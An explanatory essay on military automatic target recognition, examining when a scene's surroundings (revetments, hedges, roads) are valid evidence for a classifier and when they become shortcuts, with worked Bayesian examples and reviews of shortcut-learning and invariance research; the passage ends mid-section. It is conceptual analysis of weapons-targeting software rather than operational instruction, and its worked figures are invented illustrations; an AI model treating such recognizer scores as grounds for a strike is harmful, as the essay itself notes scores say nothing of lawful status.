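# Surroundings as Evidence or Shortcut in Automatic Target Recognition

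## What a target recognizer sees and what counts as context

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data, such as photographs, infrared images or radar returns, and assigns them to classes of military interest, such as tank, missile launcher or warship. A cruder form of the task is about as old as radar. Operators in the Second World War told bombers from fighters by the sound of the returned signal. Software now does much of the sorting. It directs analysts to the few places in a large image worth checking, and it can also help guide a missile.

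Whatever the sensor, it captures part of an object's surroundings along with the object, such as a road, a field, an earth wall or other vehicles. These surroundings are often relevant to identifying the object. A recognizer may use them because its designers intended it to or because its training happened to reward it. Using them can improve the recognizer's answers, but it can also produce answers that are correct only in the places where the designers collected their images.

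### From image to label

An aircraft might image several square kilometres of farmland where a missile launcher stands at the edge of a wood. It uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud. Each pixel records how strongly one patch of ground reflects the radar. Engineers call the return from the ground and objects around a target clutter. Clutter varies with the terrain, and *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (2022) lists the different background statistics of tree cover, water, dirt and road among the things that make radar scenes hard to search.

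*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the work into two stages. Detection locates candidate regions in the large image, and classification names the category of each. A common detector averages the brightness of the pixels in a ring around each spot and flags the spot if it is brighter than that average by a set factor. Engineers choose the factor to keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant, whether the ground is dark water or bright woodland. The surroundings therefore affect even the first stage, but only by setting the threshold. A launcher beside bright trees must be brighter to be flagged than the same launcher in an open field.

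For each flagged spot, the software cuts out a chip, a small image containing one candidate object, and passes it to a classifier. In current work the classifier is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that training tunes until its outputs match labelled examples. *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026), which measures how much compression hurts recognition, uses a small network with three layers of filters. The network pools the filter responses from the whole chip into 128 numbers, then converts these into three scores, one each for the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-70 troop carrier and the T-72 tank.

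Nothing in the network's arithmetic distinguishes vehicle pixels from grass pixels, so any filter response that helps to separate the three classes will contribute to the scores, wherever in the chip it arises. The network also has no output for "none of these", so if the detector flags a tractor, the tractor still gets a BMP-2 score, a BTR-70 score and a T-72 score.

The system then reports only the detections that score above a threshold. If the launcher at the edge of the wood scores 0.7 for its class, the system reports it at a threshold of 0.6 and drops it at 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but raises more false alarms. Finally, an analyst looks at the chip, usually with the wider scene around it, and accepts or rejects the label. How much this review adds depends on whether the analyst uses evidence not already reflected in the score. If the score was high because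 of an earth wall around the vehicle, and the analyst accepts the label because of the same wall, the review does not independently confirm the label.

### Why the ground is always in the picture

A square chip cut around a vehicle also contains background, because vehicles are longer than they are wide and can sit at any angle to the image grid. A tank hull about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide, at 45 degrees to the grid, fills less than half of the smallest upright square that contains it, which is about 7.4 metres a side. Real chips are larger because the software cannot locate the object's exact edges in advance. The same hull covers about 6 per cent of a chip 20 metres across.

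That share stays the same if the image gets coarser, but the vehicle shows less detail. At a resolution of half a metre, the hull covers about a hundred resolvable patches, enough to suggest a turret. At 2 metres it covers about six, and a tank, a lorry and a shed look much alike. A road or a ring of earth walls stays recognizable because it is tens or hundreds of metres across. A distant object in front of a camera also loses detail, because doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the pixels on it. Surroundings matter more in poor images because they can still be recognized after the target's detail is lost.

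Analysts grade imagery on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9 and lists tasks an analyst should be able to do at each level. At level 2 for visible-light images, the *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* includes identifying a site for the SA-5, a Soviet long-range surface-to-air missile, from its road pattern and layout. IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) gives the ground resolved distance at that level, roughly the smallest detail an interpreter can make out, as 4.5 to 9 metres. A tank would be a smudge at that resolution, but the site is still identifiable because its roads are large and their arrangement is unusual.

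Further up the scale, some tasks specify the surroundings. At level 4 an analyst can identify tracked and wheeled vehicles by general type "when in groups". At level 5, with detail of about a metre, the task is to tell the launch vehicle of the SS-25, a road-mobile Russian ballistic missile, from its support vans "in a known support base". Telling the same vehicles apart on an unfamiliar road would be harder. The scale is good evidence that professionals rely on surroundings, but it doesn't show how far they should, because it grades images and contains no figures on how often analysts get these identifications right.

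### One vehicle, three claims

The SS-25 is launched from a transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), a vehicle that carries, raises and fires missiles. If an analyst reports a TEL at the edge of that wood, the report contains up to three claims, and each later claim can be wrong even if the one before it is right.

The first claim is presence, meaning that an object is there and the bright spot is not a boulder or a radar artifact. The second is type, for example that the object is a TEL and not a long crane truck on a similar chassis. The third is status, meaning that the object may lawfully be attacked. A TEL in a museum yard has the right type but probably the wrong status. A crane truck that an army uses to load missiles may be a lawful target even though its type is not military.

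Surroundings bear differently on an object's presence, type and status. A revetment, for example, is an earth or concrete wall that protects a parked weapon or vehicle. Armies leave many revetments empty, so the wall alone is weak evidence that anything is inside. If a vehicle is there, the wall is evidence of its type, since a weapon becomes more likely than a tractor. As evidence of status, the wall shows that somebody built the place for military use, but not who uses it now. A classifier's score for "TEL" concerns only type. No step from sensor to threshold computes status, so anyone who reads a high score as permission to strike is adding their own claim about status.

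### Context and base rates

Context is everything in the scene, or known about it, other than the object itself. Clutter, the radar return from the ground around the target, is the part of context that appears in a radar chip. Context also includes information that never appears as pixels, such as the date, the map position, or a report that a missile unit moved into the district last week. Shadow is a borderline case because it falls on the ground outside the vehicle but gets its outline from the vehicle.

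The base rate, the share of candidates that belong to the class, is a piece of context that matters before anyone looks at a chip. Suppose the detector flags 10,000 objects across a wide region and ten of them are transporter erector launchers (TELs). If the classifier correctly labels nine TELs in ten and mistakes one in a hundred of the other objects for a TEL, it will report nine real TELs and about a hundred false ones, so about one TEL report in twelve will be correct.

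If the same classifier examines 1,000 objects inside a missile base, 100 of them TELs, it reports 90 real ones and nine false ones, so a report is correct about nine times in ten. Even if the chips from the two places look identical, an analyst is right to trust a report from the base more, because of context alone. A narrower cue, such as a nearby road, should shift the odds according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the cue occurs with the class than without it.

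Both calculations assume that the classifier's error rates are the same in the region as in the base, which can be wrong.

### Shortcuts and the tests that miss them

Designers usually split their labelled images at random into a training set, which they use to adjust the network, and a test set, which they hold back to measure its performance. The test can show whether the network has merely memorized its training images, but not whether it relies on a peculiarity common to both sets.

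If the designers collected all their pictures of TELs at one base, on concrete, and all their pictures of crane trucks on building sites, on mud, a rule that checks only for concrete will score perfectly in training. It will also score perfectly on the test set, because the held-back pictures have the same backgrounds. Testing on new pictures taken at the same base on another day would not expose the problem, since the TELs would still be on concrete.

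Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect with a toy example. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fitted the training data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. To show which rule a network has learned, a test needs pictures that differ from the training data in a way that makes the rules give different answers.

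The same paper describes a medical case closer to target recognition. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token that appeared on the scans, and to use the fact that some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. The token gave real information about the base rate at the original hospitals, but it was useless on scans from elsewhere.

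A shortcut is a cue that separates the classes in the training and test data but fails under the conditions of use. Because this depends on the conditions of use, nobody can tell from the image alone whether a cue is a shortcut. Concrete under a TEL is a shortcut if the enemy disperses its launchers to forest tracks, but may be a good cue if they never leave the base. The field uses the term more loosely, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, sets out competing definitions.

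Testing on data from a single collection is still common. The compression study used MSTAR, a popular public set of radar images of military vehicles. It trained its classifier on chips taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and tested it on 300 chips taken at 15 degrees, with an accuracy of 89.3 per cent. This design is reasonable for studying compression, because it compares the same chips before and after compression. But the accuracy figure is of very little use for predicting performance on unfamiliar ground.

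The best-known example of a shortcut is a story about tanks. Army researchers trained a neural network to recognize photographs of camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified every photograph held back from training. On new photographs it did no better than chance, because the tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

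The story of a neural network that learned to detect some other cue in photographs instead of tanks is probably untrue. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected versions that disagree about the decade, the country, the tanks and the cue, and found no primary source for any of them. The story most likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in the early 1960s. He suggested that a tank-finding network might be responding to brightness, but nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

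Gwern adds that a modern network would be unlikely to fail in quite this way, since designers now routinely standardize brightness and train on shifted, flipped and recoloured copies of each image. That is fair for brightness, but these steps do much less about surroundings, because a shifted or flipped chip of a vehicle in a revetment still contains the revetment. Researchers have also measured networks and simpler classifiers losing accuracy on images from other sources, though seldom all of it. In one case Gwern cites, Torralba and Efros found that a car classifier fell from 57 to 36 per cent when they moved it from one public image collection to another.

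### The interpreter's habit

Photo interpreters use surroundings on purpose. *The 5 Ss*, a US Army lesson, lists the factors that identify an object in an aerial photograph as size, shape, shadow, shade and surroundings. Interpreters turn to surroundings when several kinds of object share a shape, or when an object is too small to identify by its size, shape or shadow. They learn that antitank positions tend to lie near roadblocks and that radar units accompany antiaircraft guns. They look for tank tracks that lead up to a building but not away from it. Another lesson, *Analyze Military Activities*, treats wheel marks across fields as a military sign because civilian drivers normally keep to the road.

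Each of these rules can fail. Farmers drive across fields, and an army that knows the rule about tracks can brush its tracks out. Yet nobody would call the interpreter's method a defect, and the interpreter can at least state the rule and ask whether it applies in this district and season. A network whose TEL score rises whenever a chip contains an earth wall seems to draw the same inference, and it may do as well as the interpreter or better on a test set from the same base. Why is the habit sound in one recognizer and a fault in another?

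## When surroundings are evidence and when they are a shortcut

An interpreter who treats an earth wall as evidence of a missile launcher and a network whose launcher score rises near earth walls both use the same cue. The weight they give it is right if it matches how often launchers and other vehicles currently stand behind such walls in the area being observed, and if nobody has already counted the wall as evidence. Bayes' rule, the probability rule for updating a belief on new evidence, expresses both conditions mathematically.

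### One launcher in a hundred

The rule is simplest in odds, the chance for a claim divided by the chance against it:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × P(cue | launcher) / P(cue | other vehicle)

The bar means "given", so P(cue | launcher) is the share of launchers that show the cue. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, a detector flags 10,000 vehicles in a district, and 100 of them are launchers, so the odds that any one vehicle is a launcher are 1:99. Software that examines only the vehicle finds a launcher's shape in 80 per cent of launchers and 4 per cent of other vehicles. That is a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the odds for a vehicle with that shape to 20:99, a probability of about 17 per cent. The software finds the shape in 80 launchers and 396 other vehicles.

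Launchers in this district stand in revetments 60 per cent of the time and other vehicles 2 per cent of the time, a ratio of 30. For a vehicle with the right shape in a revetment, the odds of being a launcher are now 600:99, a probability of 86 per cent. This corresponds to 48 launchers and about 8 other vehicles.

Then habits change. Ordinary trucks may start to shelter in revetments, or the launchers may leave them.

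| Habits in the district | Launchers in revetments | Other vehicles in revetments | Likelihood ratio | Right shape, in a revetment | Right shape, in the open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 2% | 30 | 86% | 8% |
| Trucks move in | 60% | 30% | 2 | 29% | 10% |
| Launchers disperse | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 9% | 18% |

The last column is included because a missing cue is also evidence. As long as launchers stay in their revetments, seeing a vehicle in the open lowers the probability that it is a launcher from 17 to 8 per cent.

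A recognizer that kept using the learned ratio of 30 would still score every right-shaped vehicle in a revetment at 86 per cent. After the trucks moved in, about 167 vehicles would get that score, 48 of them launchers. After the launchers dispersed, about 44 vehicles would get it, four of them launchers, and the other 76 right-shaped launchers would score 8 per cent because they stood in the open. A test on images from before the change would not reveal these errors.

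The ratio of 30 was correct when the recognizer learned it. After the trucks arrive, the wall is still weak evidence. It raises the probability from 17 to 29 per cent, so a recognizer that ignored it would perform slightly worse. The wall becomes a shortcut when the recognizer uses a ratio that no longer holds.

### Counting the same wall twice

Each cue should be counted only once in the multiplication. If the software has already used the wall to score a chip at 86 per cent, and an analyst who sees the wall multiplies by 30 again, the odds go from 600:99 to 18,000:99, or 99.5 per cent. About one in seven vehicles scored at 86 per cent is something else, but the analyst believes it is one in 180. The mistake is easy to make because the analyst can't tell from a single number which cues went into it. Software that displayed the 17 per cent for shape and the factor of 30 for the wall separately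 would make the mistake much harder to make.

The base rate can be counted twice in the same way. Suppose one program scores the shape alone, at 20:99, and another scores the wall alone, at 30:99 or 23 per cent, and both scores already include the base rate of 1:99. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2023) merges two such scores by adding their log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) and subtracting the log-odds of the base rate once. Here that gives 600:99 again. Without the subtraction the result is 600:9,801, about 6 per cent. An earlier method by Jiang and Veitch omits the subtraction, which is harmless if the two classes are equally common, but they hardly ever are in a search for launchers.

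The merging rule holds only if the cues are independent given the class. Launchers with the right shape must be as likely as other launchers to stand behind a wall, and the same must be true among other vehicles. Many pairs of cues fail this condition. Suppose a worn track leads into 95 per cent of revetments, whoever parks there, and into 5 per cent of other parking places. Launchers then have a track 59 per cent of the time and other vehicles 7 per cent, a ratio of almost 9. Multiplying the odds by this ratio would raise the probability of a launcher from 86 per cent to 98. But among vehicles already in revetments, launchers and other vehicles have tracks equally often, so the track adds nothing and the probability stays at 86 per cent. The correct factor for a second cue is its ratio among vehicles that already show the first.

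When two cues are dependent, they can also be stronger evidence together than the product of their separate strengths. A warm engine and undisturbed ground around the wheels are each common on their own, but a vehicle with both may be running its engine to power something.

A network trained on whole chips mostly avoids these errors within its training data, because training adjusts all the weights together to get the final answer right, so a redundant cue gets little extra weight. The risk arises when one program or person takes another's score and adds evidence to it.

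### Why a cue goes with the class

Bayes' rule treats a shadow and a patch of concrete alike, since each enters only as a likelihood ratio. Whether that ratio will hold depends on why the cue and the class occur together. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) separates features that cause an object to be in a scene from features that the object's presence causes. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives the example of a car, which is there because of the road and casts a shadow. In military scenes, cues can also come from equipment that works with a target and from accidents of data collection.

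Vehicles cause shadows and tracks. A shadow depends on geometry and not on the enemy's habits, so this cue varies mainly with the sensor. On level ground, a vehicle 3 metres high casts a radar shadow about 10 metres long if the radar looks down at 17 degrees, and about 5 metres long at 30 degrees. A network trained at one angle may do badly at the other. A full-size dummy also casts the same shadow as a real vehicle. Tracks are less reliable evidence, because they remain after the vehicle has gone and a bulldozer leaves similar ones.

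Cover and passable ground help determine where vehicles go. A launcher crew wants protection from view and blast, and ground that will bear the weight, so it favours wood edges, hard roads and revetments. These cues can weaken when conditions change. Trees lose their leaves, bogs freeze, and a commander who learns that the other side watches revetments has a good reason to leave them. The cues are also often weak because lorry drivers want firm ground too. Walls and pads that an army builds for one weapon, like those at Chinese surface-to-air missile sites, are more specific. Ground is probably most useful for ruling places out, since what looks like a heavy vehicle in the middle of an unfrozen lake is almost certainly something else.

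Equipment that works with the launcher might include a radar, a command vehicle or a lorry with spare missiles. The interpreter's rule about radars and antiaircraft guns relies on such equipment being nearby. It fails if the unit spreads out, or if the enemy parks an old radar beside some dummies. The reasoning also becomes circular if software labels a blurred vehicle as a radar because a launcher seems to stand beside it, then raises the launcher's score because of the radar, without new evidence.

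The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Shadows, cover and companion equipment go with launchers in the world. If every launcher in a dataset was photographed at a single base, the concrete under them may go with launchers only in the images. Its likelihood ratio may then be enormous in the data but close to 1 in the field. In MSTAR, the public radar dataset, the ground in an image chip carries information about which vehicle stood on it. The survey adds that someone can also create such a correlation deliberately by tampering with the training data.

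One cue can have more than one of these origins. Revetments shelter launchers, so the correlation exists in the world. But if the collectors photographed launchers only in revetments and trucks only on roads, no truck in the data appears beside a revetment wall, and a network may treat the wall as nearly conclusive evidence of a launcher when its real ratio is 30. Sampling has then exaggerated a valid cue, which is harder to notice than an absurd cue.

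### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Machine-learning papers call a cue "spurious" if a model should not rely on it, but they differ on what makes a cue spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that comes from chance or a common cause. *Probing the Probes* (2025) stays close to that definition and counts a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. The revetment is spurious by this test, because a launcher on an open road is still a launcher. So is the launcher's shadow, which disappears on a cloudy day. Much good evidence can be absent in the same way, so the test counts it as spurious too.

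*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, uses a broader definition that includes any pairing in which an attribute changes the probability of a class. Both the wall and the missile tube on the launcher's back meet this definition. *UNMASK* uses it to collect candidates and then investigates which of them a trained model relies on. The breadth is reasonable for that purpose, but using the definition to judge cues would mean rejecting every informative one.

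In practice, few researchers argue from causes. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that did. The rest judged a correlation by what it did for the model, and Bell and Wang sort these judgements into four frames. Generalizability (whether a cue holds on unseen data) appears in 126 papers, relevance to the task in 104, harmfulness in 80, and human-likeness (whether a person would use the same cue) in 53. Some papers use more than one frame.

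Researchers who judge by relevance usually treat the object as relevant and the background as irrelevant. Bell and Wang object that which part is relevant depends on the list of labels. ImageNet, a large public image collection, contains a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, and the fish is the relevant part only because the list includes "tench" and not "angler". *Navigating Shortcuts* makes the same point with birds. Their habitat is spurious when the task is to sort them by body, and the reverse is true when the task is to sort them by habitat.

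The task determines whether the revetment is part of what a label means. A label for an occupied missile position covers both the wall and the vehicle, while a label for the vehicle's type covers only the vehicle. The wall can still be evidence of the type, though. In the invented district, it raises the probability that the vehicle is a launcher from 17 to 86 per cent.

Bell and Wang object that researchers who appeal to generalizability seldom specify which data a cue should generalize to, and that no cue generalizes to everything. A revetment cue may carry over to the same army's other bases but fail on forest tracks. Their objection seems to be a reason to name the place, season and opponent rather than to drop the generalizability frame. The cue's likelihood ratio under those conditions then answers the question. The frame's weak point in war is that the opponent helps choose the conditions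 of use.

The revetment is a good cue by the standard of human-likeness, since photo interpreters use it. But an interpreter who learned last year's habits would overrate it just as the network does. The standard would also exclude differences in radar return that software can measure but that are too fine for people to see. Bell and Wang raise a similar doubt, because developers often want systems that outperform people.

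The papers on harmfulness are mostly about social harm, such as hiring software that marked down women's applications. In target recognition, the harm comes from what people do with the label. One wrong report in seven may be tolerable if a report only sends an analyst to look, but it is very serious if a report releases a weapon. The wall and its ratio are the same in both cases. Harm is therefore relevant to the choice of threshold and the permitted use of the score, but has little bearing on whether the wall is evidence.

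Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use a narrower, testable definition of "harmful": a feature is harmful if it alone makes the classifier name a class when no object of that class is in the image. They accept that people also use context to become more confident. In ImageNet, a bird feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of the training pictures of hummingbirds, and several classifiers label a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird, even when there are bees on it. One person reviewed ten candidate patterns for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second person checked the findings. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

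A test for revetments would be to run the software on images of empty ones and count how often it reports a launcher. Any such report is an error, because an empty revetment contains no vehicle shape to support it. The test works only on software that can answer "none of these".

A truck in a revetment is a harder case. No launcher is present there either, but in the invented district one in seven launcher-shaped vehicles inside a revetment is not a launcher, and a recognizer that gave the wall the right weight would still mislabel those. A few wrong chips don't prove that the wall has too much weight, so the tester has to compare the share of wrong reports with the share that the odds predict. The definition also overlooks the opposite failure, in which a launcher in the open scores 8 per cent because it has no wall around it.

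Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) use the same definition of harm in *Spawrious* but test for it by rearranging the backgrounds, which exposes both kinds of failure. They generated about 152,000 images of four dog breeds in six settings. In one version, 97 per cent of the bulldogs in one training set and 87 per cent in another stand in a desert, and the rest stand on a beach. In the test set, every bulldog stands on dirt, which appeared mostly with Labradors in training.

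### Keeping only the stable cues

Lynch and colleagues deliberately used two different percentages. If a cue's link with the class varies between two training sets, that variation is a warning that the link may not last. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) builds a method on this idea. Its example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels by green or beige ground, and fails on cows at the beach. Suppose that 80 per cent of the cows in pictures from one country stand in pasture, and 90 per cent in pictures from another. The shape of a cow is the same in both, so a learner given the country of each picture can infer that shape is the safer guide. Mixing all the pictures before splitting them, as designers usually do, destroys this information.

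The method looks for a representation, a way of turning each image into a list of features, for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. An environment is a set of data from one place, time or set of conditions. For common ways of scoring errors, this requirement means that the expected label for given features must be the same in every environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues' simplest case has two cues and a quantity to predict. The quantity equals the first cue plus noise, and the second cue equals the quantity plus a little more noise. If the noise in the quantity has a variance of 10, the best prediction from both cues gives them weights of 0.09 and 0.91. With a variance of 20, the weights become 0.05 and 0.95. The best prediction from the first cue alone gives it a weight of 1 in both cases. That prediction is less accurate than the one from both cues as long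 as the second cue's relation to the quantity stays the same, but if something distorts the second cue, the error of any rule that uses it can grow without limit. Arjovsky and colleagues want the rule with the smallest worst-case error, so they drop the second cue.

A recognizer built this way, and trained on bases with different parking habits, would ignore the revetment and assign 17 per cent to any right-shaped vehicle. The enemy could then not mislead it with walls. But in the original district it would assign 17 per cent to a right-shaped vehicle in a revetment instead of 86, and with a threshold of 50 per cent it would report no launchers at all. *GRIT* (2025) notes that features with an unstable link to the label can still help where the training data came from, so removing them may reduce accuracy there. *GRIT* finds which features to remove by using pairs of images, some of which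 differ in the background. It needs enough pairs to cover the unstable features, and they must be clean enough that it doesn't remove stable features too.

It is harder to find out which cues are stable. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that the images alone can't settle this, because stable and unstable features both predict the class. The information has to come from relevant differences between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a large collection don't count as two environments. Ten bases of one army with one parking rule would hardly be better, because the wall's ratio would be 30 at each of them and the method would classify the wall as stable. The guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues that stability in training carries over to new environments covers only linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the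 number of features. They could not prove a version for nonlinear models, though two environments were often enough in their experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also examines when a few training environments can reveal what holds across many.

The theory also fits recognition awkwardly. It equates the stable rule with the rule that uses only the direct causes of the label. But a launcher's silhouette is an effect of its being a launcher, while a revetment is, if anything, a cause of its being in that spot. Taken literally, the theory implies that a classifier should use the revetment and ignore the silhouette. A better reading treats the label as a human annotator's judgement of the picture, which the silhouette does cause. Changes in the base rate are another difficulty, because this literature calls a cue stable if the probability of the class given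 the cue is the same everywhere. If the software is moved from a region where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher to a base where one in ten is, the same shape, with the same likelihood ratio of 20, implies a 69 per cent chance of a launcher instead of 17, so even the shape is unstable by this definition. For rare targets it is more natural to hold the likelihood ratio constant and supply the base rate separately.

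Invariant risk minimization has also done poorly in tests. On Lynch and colleagues' dog images, a mid-sized network trained with it averaged 60.6 per cent accuracy, while the same network with ordinary training averaged 63.1 per cent. The best of the six methods compared, which took a different approach, reached 71.9 per cent. *DivIL* (2025) reports a fault it calls over-invariance. In a synthetic data set where all the useful features were known, two invariance methods learned some of the stable features much less well than the rest. A recognizer with this fault might ignore the wall, as intended, but also part of the launcher's shape.

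### Measuring the cue again on site

A recognizer could instead keep using the wall as evidence and update its ratio. Ordinary training alone won't do this. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) analyses cases where unstable inputs add real information within every environment. Training on stable and unstable inputs together encourages a model to rely on the unstable ones and ignore the stable ones, and the model then fails when the environment shifts.

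Eastwood and colleagues handle stable and unstable cues separately. Their method first trains a predictor on the stable cues and calibrates it, so that about 17 per cent of the cases it scores at 17 per cent belong to the class. At the new site, the method runs this predictor on unlabelled images and uses the output as provisional labels. It then learns how the unstable cue relates to those labels, corrects for their known error rates, and combines the stable and unstable scores with the log-odds rule.

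The correction is short enough to work by hand. If a share *s* of the vehicles with the cue receive the label "launcher", the true share is

(*s* + *a* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

where *a* is the share of other vehicles that the provisional labels get right and *b* the share of launchers. In the invented district the shape test gives *a* = 0.96 and *b* = 0.8. Under the original habits it would label about 22 per cent of the vehicles in revetments as launchers, and the formula converts that to 23 per cent. After the trucks moved in, it would label 5.5 per cent, which converts to 2 per cent. Against a base rate of 1 per cent, that means a likelihood ratio of about 2 for the revetment, and so 29 per cent for a right-shaped vehicle inside one. Nobody has had to inspect a single vehicle on the ground.

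In a synthetic test, Eastwood and colleagues used a stable cue that agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time. An unstable cue agreed with it 95 and 70 per cent of the time in two training sets, but only 10 per cent of the time in the final test. Ordinary training relied on the unstable cue and scored 9.9 per cent. Invariant risk minimization used the stable cue and scored 74.9 per cent. Their new method reached 89.2 per cent, close to the 90 per cent ceiling, because a cue that is wrong nine times in ten predicts the label well when the recognizer reverses it.

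On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, the gain over ordinary training was only about 1 to 6 percentage points. On a set of medical images, all methods did about equally well after proper tuning. The synthetic result shows that the idea works when its assumptions hold and the shift is extreme, but the gains on real images are much smaller.

The main assumption is again that the two cues are independent given the class. In a second synthetic test the cues depended on each other, and the method still scored 88.6 per cent. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the dependence may have been weak in the test data, or that some looser condition is enough. A revetment could break the assumption more seriously, because its walls hide wheels and chassis. If the shape test wrongly accepted 8 per cent of trucks inside revetments, software that assumed 4 per cent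 would estimate that launchers made up 7 per cent of the vehicles there, when the truth was 2. It would then give a vehicle that passed the shape test in a revetment a 61 per cent probability of being a launcher, when the correct figure was 17.

The estimate also takes longer when targets are rare. A useful cue and a worthless one may differ only in whether 5.5 or 4.8 per cent of vehicles are labelled. Even with images of 1,000 vehicles in revetments, an estimate that 2 per cent of them are launchers would have a standard error of about one percentage point. An opponent who moves launchers every few days could change the ratio before the sensor had imaged that many vehicles.

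## Hedges, sky and road as hand-written probabilities

A designer can fix how much weight a recognizer gives to surroundings by writing it into the software as a number, usually a prior. A prior is a base rate, which the designer can set differently for different surroundings. A 2001 radar system treated a vehicle as more probable beside a hedge, and a 2017 thermal-camera system used sky, road and vegetation to classify objects too distant to show a shape. The reported gains for both systems depend heavily on what the tests contained.

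### Lowering the threshold beside a hedge

If misses and false alarms count equally, a standard radar detector reports a target at a pixel when

P(brightness | target) / P(brightness | clutter) > P(clutter) / P(target)

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the pixel's brightness, and the right side is the prior odds against a target. The standard detector uses one value for these odds across the whole image. Blacknell (2001), working at Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, objected in *Contextual information in SAR target detection* that this leaves out what people know about military vehicles, which tend to stand in fields close to hedges and woodland edges for cover and often travel in groups. His detector keeps the same rule but lets P(target) vary with the hedges, woods and other vehicles nearby.

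As a result, the threshold changes across the image. In an invented example, ground brightness follows an exponential distribution, as engineers usually assume for radar, vehicles are on average ten times as bright as the ground, and one pixel in 10,000 belongs to a vehicle. The standard rule then reports any pixel at least 12.8 times as bright as average ground. It catches 28 per cent of vehicle pixels and produces 2.8 false alarms per million pixels.

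If 80 per cent of the vehicles stand in strips beside hedges, and the strips cover 10 per cent of the land, the prior rises to 1 in 1,250 in the strips and falls to 1 in 45,000 elsewhere. The hedges change how bright a pixel must be to count as a detection, but not the pixel's brightness. The threshold drops to 10.5 beside the hedges and rises to 14.5 in the open, and the detector detects 33 per cent of vehicle pixels with 3.3 false alarms per million.

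Other vehicles are harder to use as context than hedges, because it is also uncertain whether they are vehicles. Suppose two bright spots are close together, each with a prior of 1 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 20 from its own brightness. Judged separately, each has a 17 per cent chance of being a vehicle. If a vehicle has a companion at that distance half the time, the software has to weigh four cases together: both spots are vehicles, only the left one is, only the right one is, or neither is. Each spot then has a 66 per cent chance of being a vehicle. A cruder program that treated each spot's neighbour as a confirmed vehicle would use each uncertain spot as proof of the other, raising the prior for each to 50 per cent and the final probability to 95 per cent.

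Blacknell ran his detector on simulated radar images with various combinations of contextual information. Performance improved by about 13 per cent when the detector fully exploited the context.

### What a simulated hedge can prove

In a simulation, the designer knows the truth at every pixel, can produce enough vehicles for the statistics, and can add one kind of context at a time. A result like Blacknell's shows that the mathematics works in software and roughly how much the contextual information helps if it is true.

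A simulation can't show that the information in a prior is true. A prior helps only if the simulated vehicles tend to stand where it puts them, and the person who writes the prior usually also decides where the simulator places the vehicles. In the invented example, suppose that the vehicles are placed without regard to the hedges and only 10 per cent of them stand in the strips. The detector with the hedge prior then catches 25 per cent of vehicle pixels, compared with 28 per cent with no context at all, and still produces the extra false alarms. To break even, somewhat more than 37 per cent of the vehicles have to be in the strips, and a simulation can't establish whether a particular army meets that figure. A designer can at least simulate vehicles that break the rule and report how much is lost, so that users know how wrong the prior can be before it does harm.

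The simulated hedges matter as much as the simulated vehicles. Real hedges often reflect radar more strongly than grass. If the ground in the strips were twice as bright as the detector assumed, the lowered threshold would produce about 530 false alarms per million pixels across the whole image instead of 3.3. Most detectors measure the local brightness first and would avoid many of these false alarms, but a local average is least reliable at the edge between field and hedge. Greig and Denny (2003) took a related approach, adding the object's shadow, changes between images and information from terrain databases to a standard detector, and they also used a simulated image for their examples.

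### Twenty points around a warm blob

The thermal system has the better evidence in one respect, because its designers tested it on real video. It grew out of the failure of a neural network that Rodger, Connor and Robertson (2016) described in *Classifying Objects in LWIR Imagery via CNNs*. They trained the network on images from a thermal camera made by the defence company Thales. The classes were person, land vehicle, helicopter, aeroplane, drone and false alarm, with false alarm covering things that tend to fool a detector, such as cloud edges, bushes and the corners of buildings. The network classified 97.7 per cent of 1,000 held-back images correctly, but on a long-range video it labelled 1,037 of 1,038 land-vehicle detections as drones.

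The network still rejected 95 per cent of the false alarms in that video, so it could distinguish real objects from false alarms even when it could not identify the objects. The researchers therefore retrained it with a seventh class, "long-range target", for real objects too small to identify. On new rural videos with 8,750 detections, the retrained network gave the correct class for 39.4 per cent. Combining the scores of successive detections at the same spot raised this to 39.5 per cent.

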